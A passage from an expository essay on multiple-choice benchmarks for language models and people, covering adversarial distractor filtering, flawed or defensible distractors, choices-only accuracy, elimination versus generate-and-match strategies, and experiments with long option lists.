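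Phang and colleagues found signs of this in their filtered tests. Five people had labelled each item in MNLI and in a similar test, SNLI, so the researchers could check how far the labels agreed. The items that survived filtering had lower agreement than average, and agreement fell further as the filter model got stronger. Low agreement can mean that an item is hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the researchers could not say which. In each case, the comparison between solvers comes to depend on questions that people disagree about.

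SWAG gives more direct evidence, because workers judged the selected endings one by one and called a third of them "likely". Sometimes a worker ranked a generated ending first and the real one second. Zellers and colleagues then made an extra training item with the generated ending as the correct answer, although the filter had selected it as a convincing fake. More than a fifth of SWAG's items (25,618) contain only machine-written endings.

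Screening by people removed most of these problems from the final test. Zellers and colleagues asked workers to choose between the answer marked correct and the best model's answer on 100 questions the model had missed. The workers preferred the answer marked correct 94% of the time, but they gave "both endings seem equally likely" as a reason in 12% of cases.

HellaSwag had more rounds of screening and still has some defensible distractors. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's public validation set, and compared a sample of the labels with those of human annotators. Gemini found more than one correct option in 8.0% of items, and in 11.7% of those from video captions. The answer marked correct was not the best in another 1.1%, according to Gemini. It also labelled 85.1% of items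 as having an utterly implausible distractor, such as advice to improve a car seat by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". We might expect this from a procedure that repeatedly keeps the endings people like least. People can reject such endings easily, though BERT-Large could not do so reliably in 2019.

The same trouble appears when test-makers lengthen a list of options without trying to fool anyone in particular. For *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors that brought the questions up to ten options. Gemini 1.5 Pro then flagged distractors that might be correct, and human experts reviewed them. They recorded 2,266 cases of a right answer marked as wrong, in a benchmark that ended up with 12,032 questions. After the experts removed these options, 17% of the questions had fewer than ten left.

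Without a check of this kind, a longer list can seem harder than it is. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) added five options to each of 12,000 Turkish exam questions by borrowing answers from other questions in the same subject. A language model chose the five and had instructions to avoid correct ones, but it had to choose five even when none was suitable. On 981 questions available in both versions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.7% with five options and 83.1% with ten. With ten options, it missed 115 questions that it had answered correctly with five, and on 102 of these it chose a borrowed option.

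A solver fooled by well-chosen distractors would produce the same numbers. But Bayram noticed that the losses were concentrated in questions with a negative, such as "which item does *not* belong to a group". If the key to "Which of these is not a mammal?" is "trout", the borrowed distractor "sparrow" is also correct. Accuracy fell by 24 points on questions that a keyword search marked as negative, compared with 6 points on the rest.

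Two reviewers then examined 200 of the questions, about half of them negative. One reviewer found both the key and a borrowed option defensible in 43 questions. The other found this in 15, with 25 more left unresolved. The true rate is uncertain because the reviewers had seen each other's answers when they corrected their records, and neither was an expert in all the subjects. Even the lower count could explain much of a ten-point drop.

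Ordinary tests of common sense also have this problem. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) took 125 items from each of two such tests, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. They showed people a question with just one of its options and asked how plausible that answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated two options for the same question, so comparisons between options couldn't sway the ratings. Each option got five ratings, 5,000 in total.

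In both tests, the option with the highest average rating differed from the key in 22.4% of items. In the item about Ash, who retook a failed test, "proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2, and the key, "accomplished", only 3.6. Each option had only five ratings, so some of the mismatches are probably noise. But Palta and colleagues read through the mismatched items and found that most were ambiguous or had options that did not fit the question, while most of an equal number of other items had no obvious flaw. Adversarial selection cannot explain the mismatches in Social IQa, because no model had filtered it, which is partly why Phang and colleagues chose it for their experiments.

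Palta and colleagues also gave people and nine language models the full list of options. In Social IQa, the people's majority answer matched the key on 94% of the ordinary items and 71% of the mismatched ones, while the models averaged 84% and 54%. In CommonsenseQA, the people's figure fell from 93% to 70% and the models' from 83% to 63%. Defensible distractors lowered the models' accuracy more than people's in Social IQa and slightly less in CommonsenseQA. Both tests offer few options, three in Social IQa and five in CommonsenseQA.

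## How far can elimination get without knowing the answer?

Defensible distractors make an item harder than its writer intended, but careless ones make it easier because a student can cross them out without knowing the subject. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for medical teachers, has an item about a young patient with stomach pain, constant thirst and vomiting. Students must choose what a blood test would show: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, normal blood sugar, low calcium, or blood that is too alkaline. Blood sugar has to be low, high or normal, so one of those three options must be true. If the item has only one correct answer, a student can reject low calcium and alkaline blood, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in three.

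Educators call this skill *test-wiseness*: using features of a test, rather than knowledge of its subject, to score higher.

### Clues in the options

The correct answer is often the longest. According to *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, even experienced exam writers make the mistake of writing it longer than the other options, because they want it to be beyond dispute.

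Grammar can also give away the key. The guide for medical teachers includes an item that begins "The easiest way to get an update on medical information is", followed by books, medical journals, guidelines, the internet and newspapers. Only "the internet" fits after "is", because the other options are plural. Writers tend to check the correct answer most carefully, so the distractors contain more of the grammatical slips.

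Words such as "always" and "never" are another warning sign, since one exception is enough to make the statement false. An option unlike all the others also stands out. When two options contradict each other, test-wise students assume that one of them is right and ignore the rest. This is safe only if the two cover every possibility. For example, "under 20" and "over 60" contradict each other, but both are wrong if the patient is 40.

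Such clues seem to raise students' scores by a few percentage points. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, students averaged 66% on questions whose correct answer was the longest option and 62% on questions without this flaw. They averaged 71% on questions whose wording gave clues to the answer, against 63% on those without such clues, and 51% on questions with implausible distractors, against 47% on those without them. But students also did ten points better on negatively phrased questions, which the researchers had expected to be harder, so the flawed questions may have been easier for other reasons too.

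Professionally written exams also contain clues. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, analysed 839 four-option items from the exams that Spain used in January 2026 to select trainees in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Someone who always picked the longest option would have scored 34.6%, almost ten points above chance. A program that combined eleven surface features, including length, position and absolute words, did no better, at 34.4%.

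### What rejecting some options is worth

Suppose a solver has no idea what the answer is, but can reject each distractor with probability $r$, independently of the others. It never rejects the key, and it guesses among the options that are left. Its expected score is

$$A = \frac{1 - r^{N}}{N(1-r)}.$$

| Distractors the solver can reject | 4 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
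| None | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| Half | 47% | 20% | 2% |
| 90% | 86% | 65% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 63% |

A solver who can reject 90% of distractors looks nearly expert on a question with four options, but on one with a hundred options, about ten distractors remain and the solver's guess is right only about one time in ten.

This kind of elimination therefore becomes much less useful as the list grows, with two exceptions. If a clue marks the key itself, such as the key always being the longest option, adding distractors does not hide the key. If the added distractors all share a fault, a solver who notices it can reject them together.

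### Scores without the question

Researchers measure how much a list of options reveals about the key by hiding the stem and showing a solver only the options. The solver's score is called *choices-only accuracy*. If it is well above chance, the options themselves contain clues to the key.

In an early example, BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG with the context and still scored 74.8% when Zellers and colleagues gave it only the endings. BERT was using clues in the endings that SWAG's filter had missed.

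Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, repeated the exercise on newer benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick the key from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on. The last column below applies the correction for guessing to their results. (SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions in 285 subjects, and GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag.)

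| Benchmark | Chance level | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro, without the images | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro offers ten options instead of MMLU's four, which makes its chance level much lower, yet its choices-only accuracy is slightly higher. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the cause is the distractors GPT-4 Turbo wrote to lengthen the lists. The accuracies fit this explanation. A classifier that recognised all six machine-written options would only have to choose among the original four, so it should score about 39%, as it does on MMLU. The match may be partly luck, since the two benchmarks differ in other ways. When a language model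 wrote both the questions and the options for an imitation of MMLU, choices-only accuracy rose to 61%.

HellaSwag's filter has gone out of date too. Qwen3-4B scored far higher without the stems than BERT-Large did with them in 2019.

These scores show what a program can learn to find in the options, which may be more than a model uses when it is tested normally. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

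### Two repairs that may have backfired

GoldenSwag and the two-option TruthfulQA were both attempts to fix flawed tests. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, made GoldenSwag after finding that HellaSwag's stems often had no effect on which answer models chose. When they removed the stem, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same on average, and replacing it with "Lorem ipsum" text gave a similar result. Many distractors were also badly written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which labelled the items, found grammatical errors in 6% of the keys, while 39% of items had at least one ungrammatical distractor.

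GoldenSwag keeps only a small, heavily filtered part of HellaSwag. Without the stems, models prompted with the options and given no special training do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, so in that sense the repair worked. But the trained classifier's score rose from 87% to 93%. The filtering probably removed the clues that prompted models use and left others in place. Chizhov and colleagues warn that strict filtering removes most of the video captions and leaves mainly how-to articles. Those have longer endings, which may give a classifier more information.

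TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version set one true answer against several false ones, many of which said the same thing in different words. This became a problem when testers began showing models the whole list instead of one option at a time, because a model could then ignore the near copies and pick the odd one out. After two researchers showed in 2025 that this worked well even without the question, TruthfulQA's creators released a version with only two options. They chose each false answer by hand and tried to match the true one in length and form.

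The classifier's 83% on this version does not by itself show that the repair made things worse, because random guessing would score 50% and going from five or six options to two raises anyone's score. Chandak and colleagues, though, suggest that having only two options makes the true one easier to pick out.

The creators' defence of their older results has the same weakness. Nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer list, and the creators concluded that the near copies had not helped much. But models should do better with two options anyway, so a benefit from the near copies would have shown up in this comparison only if it was very large.

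### Cheating, or working out the question?

Balepur and colleagues use a recycling question in *BenchMarker* to show two ways a solver can get an item right from the options alone. The options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A solver could use a trick and pick the can because it is the only drink. Or it could notice that the other three don't belong in a recycling bin, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer it. This second method uses much of the knowledge that the item tests.

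In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) investigated which method models use. They gave twelve models 1,000 items each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a test of school science. All the models beat chance when shown only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Writing out their reasoning first raised the models' accuracy in 15 of 36 comparisons when they saw only the options, and in 25 when they also saw the question.

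The researchers then read 180 pieces of reasoning that three models had written for ARC items without seeing the questions. Some were plainly shallow, such as one that chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Other pieces recalled facts, rejected options that were false in themselves (spiders eat insects, not grass) or tried to reconstruct the question. When a model reconstructed a question, its version had the same meaning as the real one in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered incorrectly.

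The models' written reasoning passed several standard checks here (for example, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from it more than 90% of the time), but it does not prove how they reached their answers. A harder problem is that a model might remember a question it appears to infer. The researchers could not rule this out, although none of the reconstructed questions matched the original word for word. The *BenchMarker* audit found 39% of ARC's items and 45% of MMLU's online, so they could have been in the models' training data.

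That audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of twelve benchmarks and tried to distinguish using shortcuts from inferring the question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered each item from its options, without seeing the question, and guessed what the question was. An item counted as having a shortcut only if the majority answer was right and the guessed question did not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, 83% of items were answerable from the options, but only 6% had a shortcut. The gap is plausible because an answer warning that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis reveals the question. Across the twelve benchmarks, 4% to 23% of items had shortcuts. A language model made the judgements and agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, so small differences between benchmarks mean little.

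By this measure, 12% of items had shortcuts in both MMLU-Pro and MMLU, compared with 34% in GoldenSwag and 31% in HellaSwag. The main audit found shortcuts in only 14% of HellaSwag items, so these levels are uncertain. However, the audit did find implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro items, compared with 7% of MMLU items. It also checked all the items against 19 rules for writing good questions. Distractors were implausible in 11% of items from student exams and 56% of items from other sources. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two of the rules.

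Replacing a single option can change which answer a model picks without seeing the question. One of the exam questions asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options, chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle because it was the only item that had nothing to do with heating or preserving food.

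### Do models ignore the question when they have it?

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when given it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different answers. In one pair, the first question is what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the second is which of the following increases moisture. The options for both are "the sun" and "rain". A solver who ignores the questions and always picks the same option will get exactly one of the two right.

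The researchers searched six commonsense and science benchmarks for pairs of questions in which each question's correct answer closely resembled a wrong option in the other. This gave them 820 two-option questions. A model that owed its place in the original ranking to clues in the options should have dropped sharply in the new ranking, but none of the twelve models did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many worked examples the models received. A tau of 0.88 means that only about four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

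This is good evidence that clues did not determine which of these models scored highest. But clues could still have raised the scores. If they added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same, but the increase would matter when comparing models with people. These experiments also didn't give people the options without the questions, so we can't tell whether models gain more from such clues than a test-wise student would.

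The Spanish exams provide some evidence that newer models don't rely on surface cues such as option length. The best of the twelve configurations that García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested scored 94.8%, far above the 34.6% achievable from length alone. The models were also no more likely to get an item right when its surface features pointed to the correct answer.

### When models have to reject answers

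If a question has two options, choosing the right one and choosing the wrong one are logically the same task. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Falcon to do both. They took 500 questions from each of four commonsense and science benchmarks, cut each question down to two options, and put ten worked examples in each prompt.

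Every model did worse at picking the wrong answer than the right one, on every benchmark. The smaller models often scored below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. When asked twice to pick the right option, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer about 97% of the time. But when it had to pick the wrong option, its choice was consistent with its earlier answer only 72% to 87% of the time. In many of the errors, the model gave reasons why an option was correct instead of why it was wrong.

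Such mistakes add up over a longer list. When LLaMA-2 removed one option at a time from full-length items and then chose from the rest, it became less accurate with each removal. Narrowing a hundred options to one takes 99 removals. If each removal had a 1% risk of eliminating the correct answer, that answer would be left at the end only 37% of the time, as in the fixed-trap model.

Elimination worked better when the model did not have to argue against an option. In *PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023), a small model, FLAN-T5-XL, scored every option, and a simple rule removed those with below-average scores. The model then chose from the rest. This beat ordinary prompting on five of eight reasoning tasks and came close on the other three. In a further test, it gained 7 to 19 points on four logic tasks and lost 2 to 6 on four tasks that relied more on common sense or social knowledge. Even with the most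 cautious rule, which removed only the lowest-scoring option, the correct answer survived 91.9% of the time at best.

No one appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on models from 2026. The gap between choosing and rejecting was already smaller for larger models in 2023, and the models that reasoned without seeing the question in 2025 sometimes rejected options successfully, so current models may no longer have the same difficulty. Educators have a scoring method that could test this more directly. Students cross out wrong options one by one and stop when they are no longer sure, as Balepur and colleagues describe in their paper on the multiple-choice format.

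*WiCkeD* tests whether a model can reject every option. It takes an existing item, removes one option at random and adds "None of the above". If the removed option was correct, "None of the above" becomes the correct answer. This method would not work for items that ask for the best answer, because removing the best option would make the second best correct. The researchers used a classifier to identify these items, about a fifth of those in MMLU and its variants, and left them unchanged.

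Across six benchmarks, 18 open models lost 12.1 points on average. A solver that scored 71% on the original items, about the models' average, and never picked "None of the above" would miss every item whose correct answer had been removed. Given how many items changed and how many options they have, it would lose roughly 13 points. The average model did only slightly better, though it may have lost some of its points by choosing "None of the above" when the correct answer was still there.

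The losses ranged from 7 to 20 points. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most, while a Qwen model of the same size trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 lost the least. When the models wrote out their reasoning on the three MMLU benchmarks, the average loss hardly fell (from 5.6 points to 5.2), but the two DeepSeek-R1 models lost only 2 to 2.5 points. The experiment did not include people or closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Students also tend to avoid "None of the above" when it is correct, so part of the loss may be a weakness that models share with them.

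## Why might someone who understands the subject do better than elimination?

A solver who uses elimination has to rule out every wrong answer, while one who already knows the answer can skip most of them. Coderre, Harasym and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies*, asked doctors and students about a 33-year-old woman who has had diarrhoea for a year and lost 9 kg. She had surgery for stomach ulcers at 20, and her blood tests show low vitamin B12 and high folate. The question lists fifteen diagnoses, from bacterial overgrowth to viral gastroenteritis.

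A doctor may know that bacteria can multiply in the small bowel after such surgery, using up B12 and producing folate. They can then think of bacterial overgrowth before looking at the list, and find it there. A student who doesn't make the connection has to find a reason to reject each of the other fourteen diseases.

### The argument step by step

The case for generate and match over elimination has four premises:

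1. To reach the key by elimination alone, a solver has to reject every distractor.
2. There is some risk of failing to reject each distractor, so every added distractor lowers the chance of rejecting them all.
3. A solver who works out the answer from the stem does so without the list, so the length of the list doesn't affect this step.
4. Once the solver has an answer in mind, finding it on a long list is almost as reliable as finding it on a short one.

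If these hold, generate and match will overtake elimination once the list is long enough, even if it does worse on a short list.

For example, suppose one solver rejects each distractor 99% of the time and never rejects the correct answer. Another works out the correct answer to 80% of the questions and always finds it on the list.

| Method | 4 options | 10 options | 23 options | 50 options | 100 options |
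|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination until only the key is left | 97% | 91% | 80% | 61% | 37% |
| Elimination, then a guess among the options left | 99% | 96% | 90% | 79% | 63% |
| Generate and match | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first row follows the fixed-trap formula with $e$ at 1% and crosses the 80% line at about 23 options. If the solver may guess when several options are left, it crosses at about 47.

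These crossing points depend heavily on the assumed rates. A solver who rejects each distractor with 99.9% reliability would still score 91% with a hundred options, and would fall behind only beyond about 220 options. The crossing also comes later if the solver's mistakes cluster on the same questions.

Under Premise 2, the solver considers distractors one at a time, but someone who knows the subject can often reject them in groups, which can make elimination work on long lists too. With a patient who has trouble swallowing, a specialist might first decide whether something is blocking the gullet or its muscles are failing, which removes many diseases at once. If each decision halves the list, seven decisions reduce a hundred options to one. If each decision is 99% reliable, all seven are right 93% of the time.

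The fourth premise fails when the list contains answers very similar to the right one. The fifteen diagnoses include both Crohn's colitis and Crohn's ileitis, which affect different parts of the bowel. A solver who has only worked out "Crohn's disease" still has to choose between them, and a longer list is likely to contain more such pairs.

Generate and match also depends a little on N, because a solver can more easily notice a mistake when the list is short. If the solver's wrong answer isn't among four options, the solver knows to try again, and a random guess will be right a quarter of the time. Guessing in those cases would raise the 80% score to 85%. A list of a hundred is more likely to include the wrong answer, and then the solver has no sign of the mistake.

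### How specialists and students use a list

Coderre and colleagues gave eight questions on digestive disease to 20 specialists and 20 final-year medical students. Half the questions had five options, and the rest had more than ten. Afterwards, each person explained how they had reached each diagnosis, and two judges classified the explanations.

The specialists mainly went through the options one by one in only 10 of their 160 answers, compared with 69 of 160 for the students. In the rest, they either recognised the disease straight away or narrowed down its causes by category. Eight of those ten answers were to questions about diarrhoea, which were the most complex, or about nausea with a metabolic cause, which lay outside their field. The specialists seem to have fallen back on elimination when they didn't recognise the case.

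The length of the list made no significant difference to how often people went through the options. Specialists did so in 5 of 80 answers with either kind of list, and students in 37 of 80 with the short lists and 32 of 80 with the long ones. However, people explained their answers after finishing the test, and may have described a neater method than the one they used. The study also doesn't establish that generating an answer caused anyone to do better, since people are most likely to use this method when they know the answer.

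### What people lose without a short list

If people who understand a subject mostly generate their answers, removing the options should lower their scores less than other people's. Newble and colleagues (1979) compared students and doctors on tests with and without options, covering what a newly qualified hospital doctor should know. Everyone did better with the options, but the junior and weaker students gained more than the competent doctors did. This fits the argument, although the doctors also had less room to improve because they already scored higher without options.

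Another test is to replace the short list of options with a very long one. In 1993, Veloski and colleagues used an alphabetical list, which makes it easy to find an answer already in mind but is of little help to someone hoping to recognise one. *Comparison between Long-Menu and Open-Ended Questions in computerized medical assessments* (Rotthoff, Baehring and colleagues, 2006) reports that this method was slow on paper and prone to errors in recording answers. Computers made it easier with the *long menu*, a hidden list that narrows as a student types.

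Students do somewhat worse without the short list. Cerutti and colleagues cite an average loss of 6.7 points in a study of such paper tests and 10.7 points in one of computerised menus. *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* cites a similar 11-point advantage for multiple choice over open questions. Lucky guesses could explain gaps of this size, since a student who knows half the answers gains ten points on average by guessing the rest among five options.

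The best comparison of long menus with ordinary lists is Cerutti and colleagues' own trial at the University of Geneva. It covered 305 medical students and 88 experimental questions, four in each of 22 real exams. In each exam, a random half of the students answered two of the questions from a short list, usually of five options, and the other two from a long menu. The other half answered the same questions, worded identically, with the formats reversed.

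Students averaged 77.8% with short lists and 71.5% with long menus, a difference of 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 9.5). This is a small loss for a list that may contain hundreds or thousands of entries. If the students had been eliminating options one by one, their scores should have fallen much further.

Of the wrong answers that students chose from the long menus, 54% had not been among the teachers' distractors. A student with one of these answers in mind would not have found it on the short list and would have had to think again.

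We can roughly estimate how much this second chance helped. Students got 28.5% of the long-menu questions wrong, so answers missing from the short list made up about 15.5% of all their answers. Replacing these with blind guesses among the five options would have raised the average score by about three points, but students shown the short list scored six points higher. If everyone else would have given the same answer in both formats, the students who had to think again were right about 40% of the time, twice as often as by guessing. They probably recognised the key or could rule out some of the distractors.

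In a survey after the trial, 85% of the 184 students who responded agreed that they reasoned differently with a long menu. Cerutti and colleagues caution that this reflects the students' impressions and doesn't establish how they reasoned. An earlier Geneva study, *Long-menu questions in computer-based assessments* (Cerutti, Blondon and Galetto, 2016), found long-menu questions about five points easier than questions with five options. But it used different questions for each format, so the questions themselves may explain the difference.

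Rotthoff and colleagues randomly divided 142 medical students into two groups that answered the same nine questions. The group that chose from a hidden menu of more than 500 terms averaged 73.3%, and the group that typed free answers averaged 73.5%. A long hidden menu seems to work like an open question that is easier to mark.

Mistakes in using the menu may account for some of the loss in Geneva. In Rotthoff and colleagues' study, students could also type their answer into a text box after using the menu. In 20 of 630 cases, the menu answer was wrong and the typed one was right. One student chose pericardial tamponade, a heart emergency, when the correct answer was ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes. These students were using the format for the first time, so such slips may be rarer with practice.

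In most studies of typed short answers, people score higher when they are given options. In *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, medical students answered the same questions in both formats. Students who typed their answers first got, on average, about one question in five wrong when typing but right when choosing from options. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, pooled six groups with 1,191 participants and found no significant difference overall. Five of the groups did worse when typing, by 0.86 standard deviations on average. The sixth group, from a study where the investigators marked the typed answers by hand, did much better when typing.

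### Where the argument is weaker

None of these studies tested people on a long adversarial list. The long menus contained every plausible term rather than distractors chosen to mislead, and students had to start typing before they saw any options. So we can't tell whether they would have kept the right answer after reading a hundred tempting alternatives.

*Extended-matching* tests come closer because people can read the whole list first. Students choose each answer from 9 to 26 options, and the same option can be correct for several questions or for none. *Multiple choice questions are superior to extended matching questions* (Eijsvogels, van den Brand and Hopman, 2013) analysed an exam that combined these questions with ordinary ones offering three to five options. The weakest first-year students averaged 6.2 out of 10 on the extended-matching questions and 4.3 on the ordinary ones, while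 the strongest averaged 8.0 and 7.5. We would expect the opposite if long lists mainly hurt people who don't know the answer. But the comparison is weak evidence because the two formats used different questions and only the ordinary ones had a penalty for wrong answers.

Generate and match also requires a question that a solver can answer before seeing the options. Nobody could predict the ending "nervously sets her fingers on the keys" from the piano stem in SWAG. A good reader might expect the woman to start playing, but would still have to compare the four endings. To test models without options, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* had to remove questions whose stems referred to the options or were unfinished sentences, which left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. This crude filter probably removed some questions that could be answered without options, but many of the others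 it removed must have depended on them.

Even with a list of options, it is sometimes hard to defend one answer as the best. *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions* points out that doctors learn to keep several possible diagnoses in mind, a skill that single best answer questions cannot test. A doctor with two strong candidates needs to know which of them is on the list and whether the list offers anything better.

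Elimination can also reflect real knowledge. A student who can't name the woman's disease may know enough to reject thirteen of the fifteen diagnoses, and then has an even chance of guessing right. Without the list, the same student would score zero. Short-list exams give some credit for this partial knowledge, which may have helped the Geneva students who had to think again.

People who understand a subject can still make mistakes that are common in their field. If experts have learned the same outdated fact, they will generate the same wrong answer. A test-maker who collects common misconceptions will put that answer on the list, and experts who see it there may take it as confirmation. In the example above, the solver then loses the warning that a missing answer would have given, which could have raised the score from 80% to 85%. The 80% of questions the solver already gets right are unaffected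 unless the options make the solver doubt a correct answer. A solver who eliminates is more exposed, because distractors selected to mislead that solver are harder to reject on every question.

The format may also affect people's ranking less than their scores. In Geneva, both formats separated strong students from weak ones about equally well. A review by Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, cited in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test*, concluded that format changes what a test measures less than people tend to assume.

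### Can language models answer first too?

The argument is for working out an answer before choosing from a list, which a language model can also do. If the model does this as reliably as a person, the argument is no reason to expect the person to do better.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, made four small models do exactly this. Each model first answered a question without seeing the options, then received the list and matched its answer to one of them. Here is how often they were right on 1,140 MMLU questions, compared with seeing the options from the start:

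| Model | Options visible from the start | Answer first, then match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 81.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 59.4% |

Three of the four models lost little or nothing, so these models can use generate and match, at least with short lists. They also gained little from it, as we would expect from the argument when questions have four options. On ARC's school science questions, all four models lost between one and seven points when they answered first.

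Answering first also made GPT-4.1 mini's choices steadier. Changing the order of the options altered its answer to 20% of the MMLU questions when it saw the options from the start, but only 13% when it had answered first. The two Claude and Llama models also became steadier on MMLU, but Qwen did not.

The matching step mattered. When Hanna and Feng replaced the model in this step with a program that picked the option with the most similar wording, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell to 47% and Claude Haiku 4.5's to 45%. A correct answer doesn't help if the solver can't match it to a key worded differently. However, a model that does the matching may also use the options to correct its first answer, so the experiment doesn't fully separate answering from matching.

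Models lose far more accuracy when they never get the list of options back. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions, and their average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model without options, fell from about 90% to about 66%. *It is Too Many Options* (2025) reports an average loss of 39 points for three older models in a similar medical comparison.

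These drops probably exaggerate how much models would lose by answering first and matching afterwards. A model that answers "Crohn's disease" may be marked wrong if the correct answer is "Crohn's ileitis", but could choose correctly from the list. Nananukul and Kejriwal also kept every question from the three tests they used, including any that might not make sense without their options. Another model marked the answers, and a human expert agreed with it on 49 of the 50 checked, so marking errors are unlikely to explain much of the drops.

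As in Newble and colleagues' study, the options mostly helped weaker solvers more. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a larger and a smaller model from each of six companies. The larger models led by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without them, and the gap grew in all six pairs. But the two models trained specifically for medicine lost the most without the options, 38 and 40 points, so specialised training did not make models less dependent on them.

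A model that can work out an answer by itself may not do so before using the options if it can see them. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models with and without options on questions that a program could mark. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Among questions that reasoning models got right only with options, the models worked out an answer, failed to find it on the list and picked the closest option about 23% of the time. In the other cases, the options may have helped in some other way, or the program may have rejected a correct free answer because it was worded differently.

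Earlier evidence suggested that models ignore the options until the end. *A Study on the Vulnerability of Test Questions against ChatGPT-based Cheating* (2024) found that ChatGPT's accuracy fell by only about two percentage points when questions had five options instead of four. ChatGPT seemed, from its written answers, to solve each question before turning to the options. The small drop fits this explanation, because a solver who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would also lose two points. But the drop would also be small if hardly anyone found the fifth option tempting.

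Seeing the options can also lead to worse answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on what characters in a story believe, including about each other's beliefs. Models trained to reason did substantially better when the researchers removed the options and asked for the answer directly. With the options visible, the models often stopped following the story step by step and looked for ways to justify one option or another. But Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off did worse without the options, falling from 56% to 51%.

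These answers are stated in the story, so a model that follows the story correctly has little need for a list of options. Medical questions more often require a model to recall a name or choose between several reasonable diagnoses, so the options supply something it may lack. Whether a model should answer first therefore depends on both the question and the length of the list. Hanna and Feng's questions almost all had four options, and they warn that their results may not apply to longer lists, where answering first should help most if the argument is right.

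## How do language models do when the list grows to a hundred options or more?

Two experiments from 2026 gave language models lists of a hundred options or more. With a hundred options, the best models kept most of their accuracy, while others that had done well with four were usually wrong. Neither experiment tested people or used distractors selected because they had fooled the models.

### One misspelt sentence among a hundred

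Lee and Son asked models to find the one misspelt sentence in a list of Korean sentences. The question gives no hint of the answer, so a model cannot generate an answer first and then match it to an option.

The researchers made 30 misspelt sentences by changing the spelling or spacing of correct ones. For each one, they built 1,000 lists at each length (4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 options), drawing the other sentences, or distractors, at random and shuffling the order. The "easy" version used short, simple distractors, while the "full" version also included long and complicated ones. Three spelling checkers had to flag every misspelt sentence and accept every distractor. The models replied with only the number of a sentence.

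The predictions in this table apply the fixed-strength model to each four-option score:

| Model | Full: 4 options | Full: 100 options | Full: predicted | Easy: 4 options | Easy: 100 options | Easy: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 72% | 99.98% | 99.0% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 52% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 86% |
| A.X 4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 20% | 97.7% | 95.1% | 56% |
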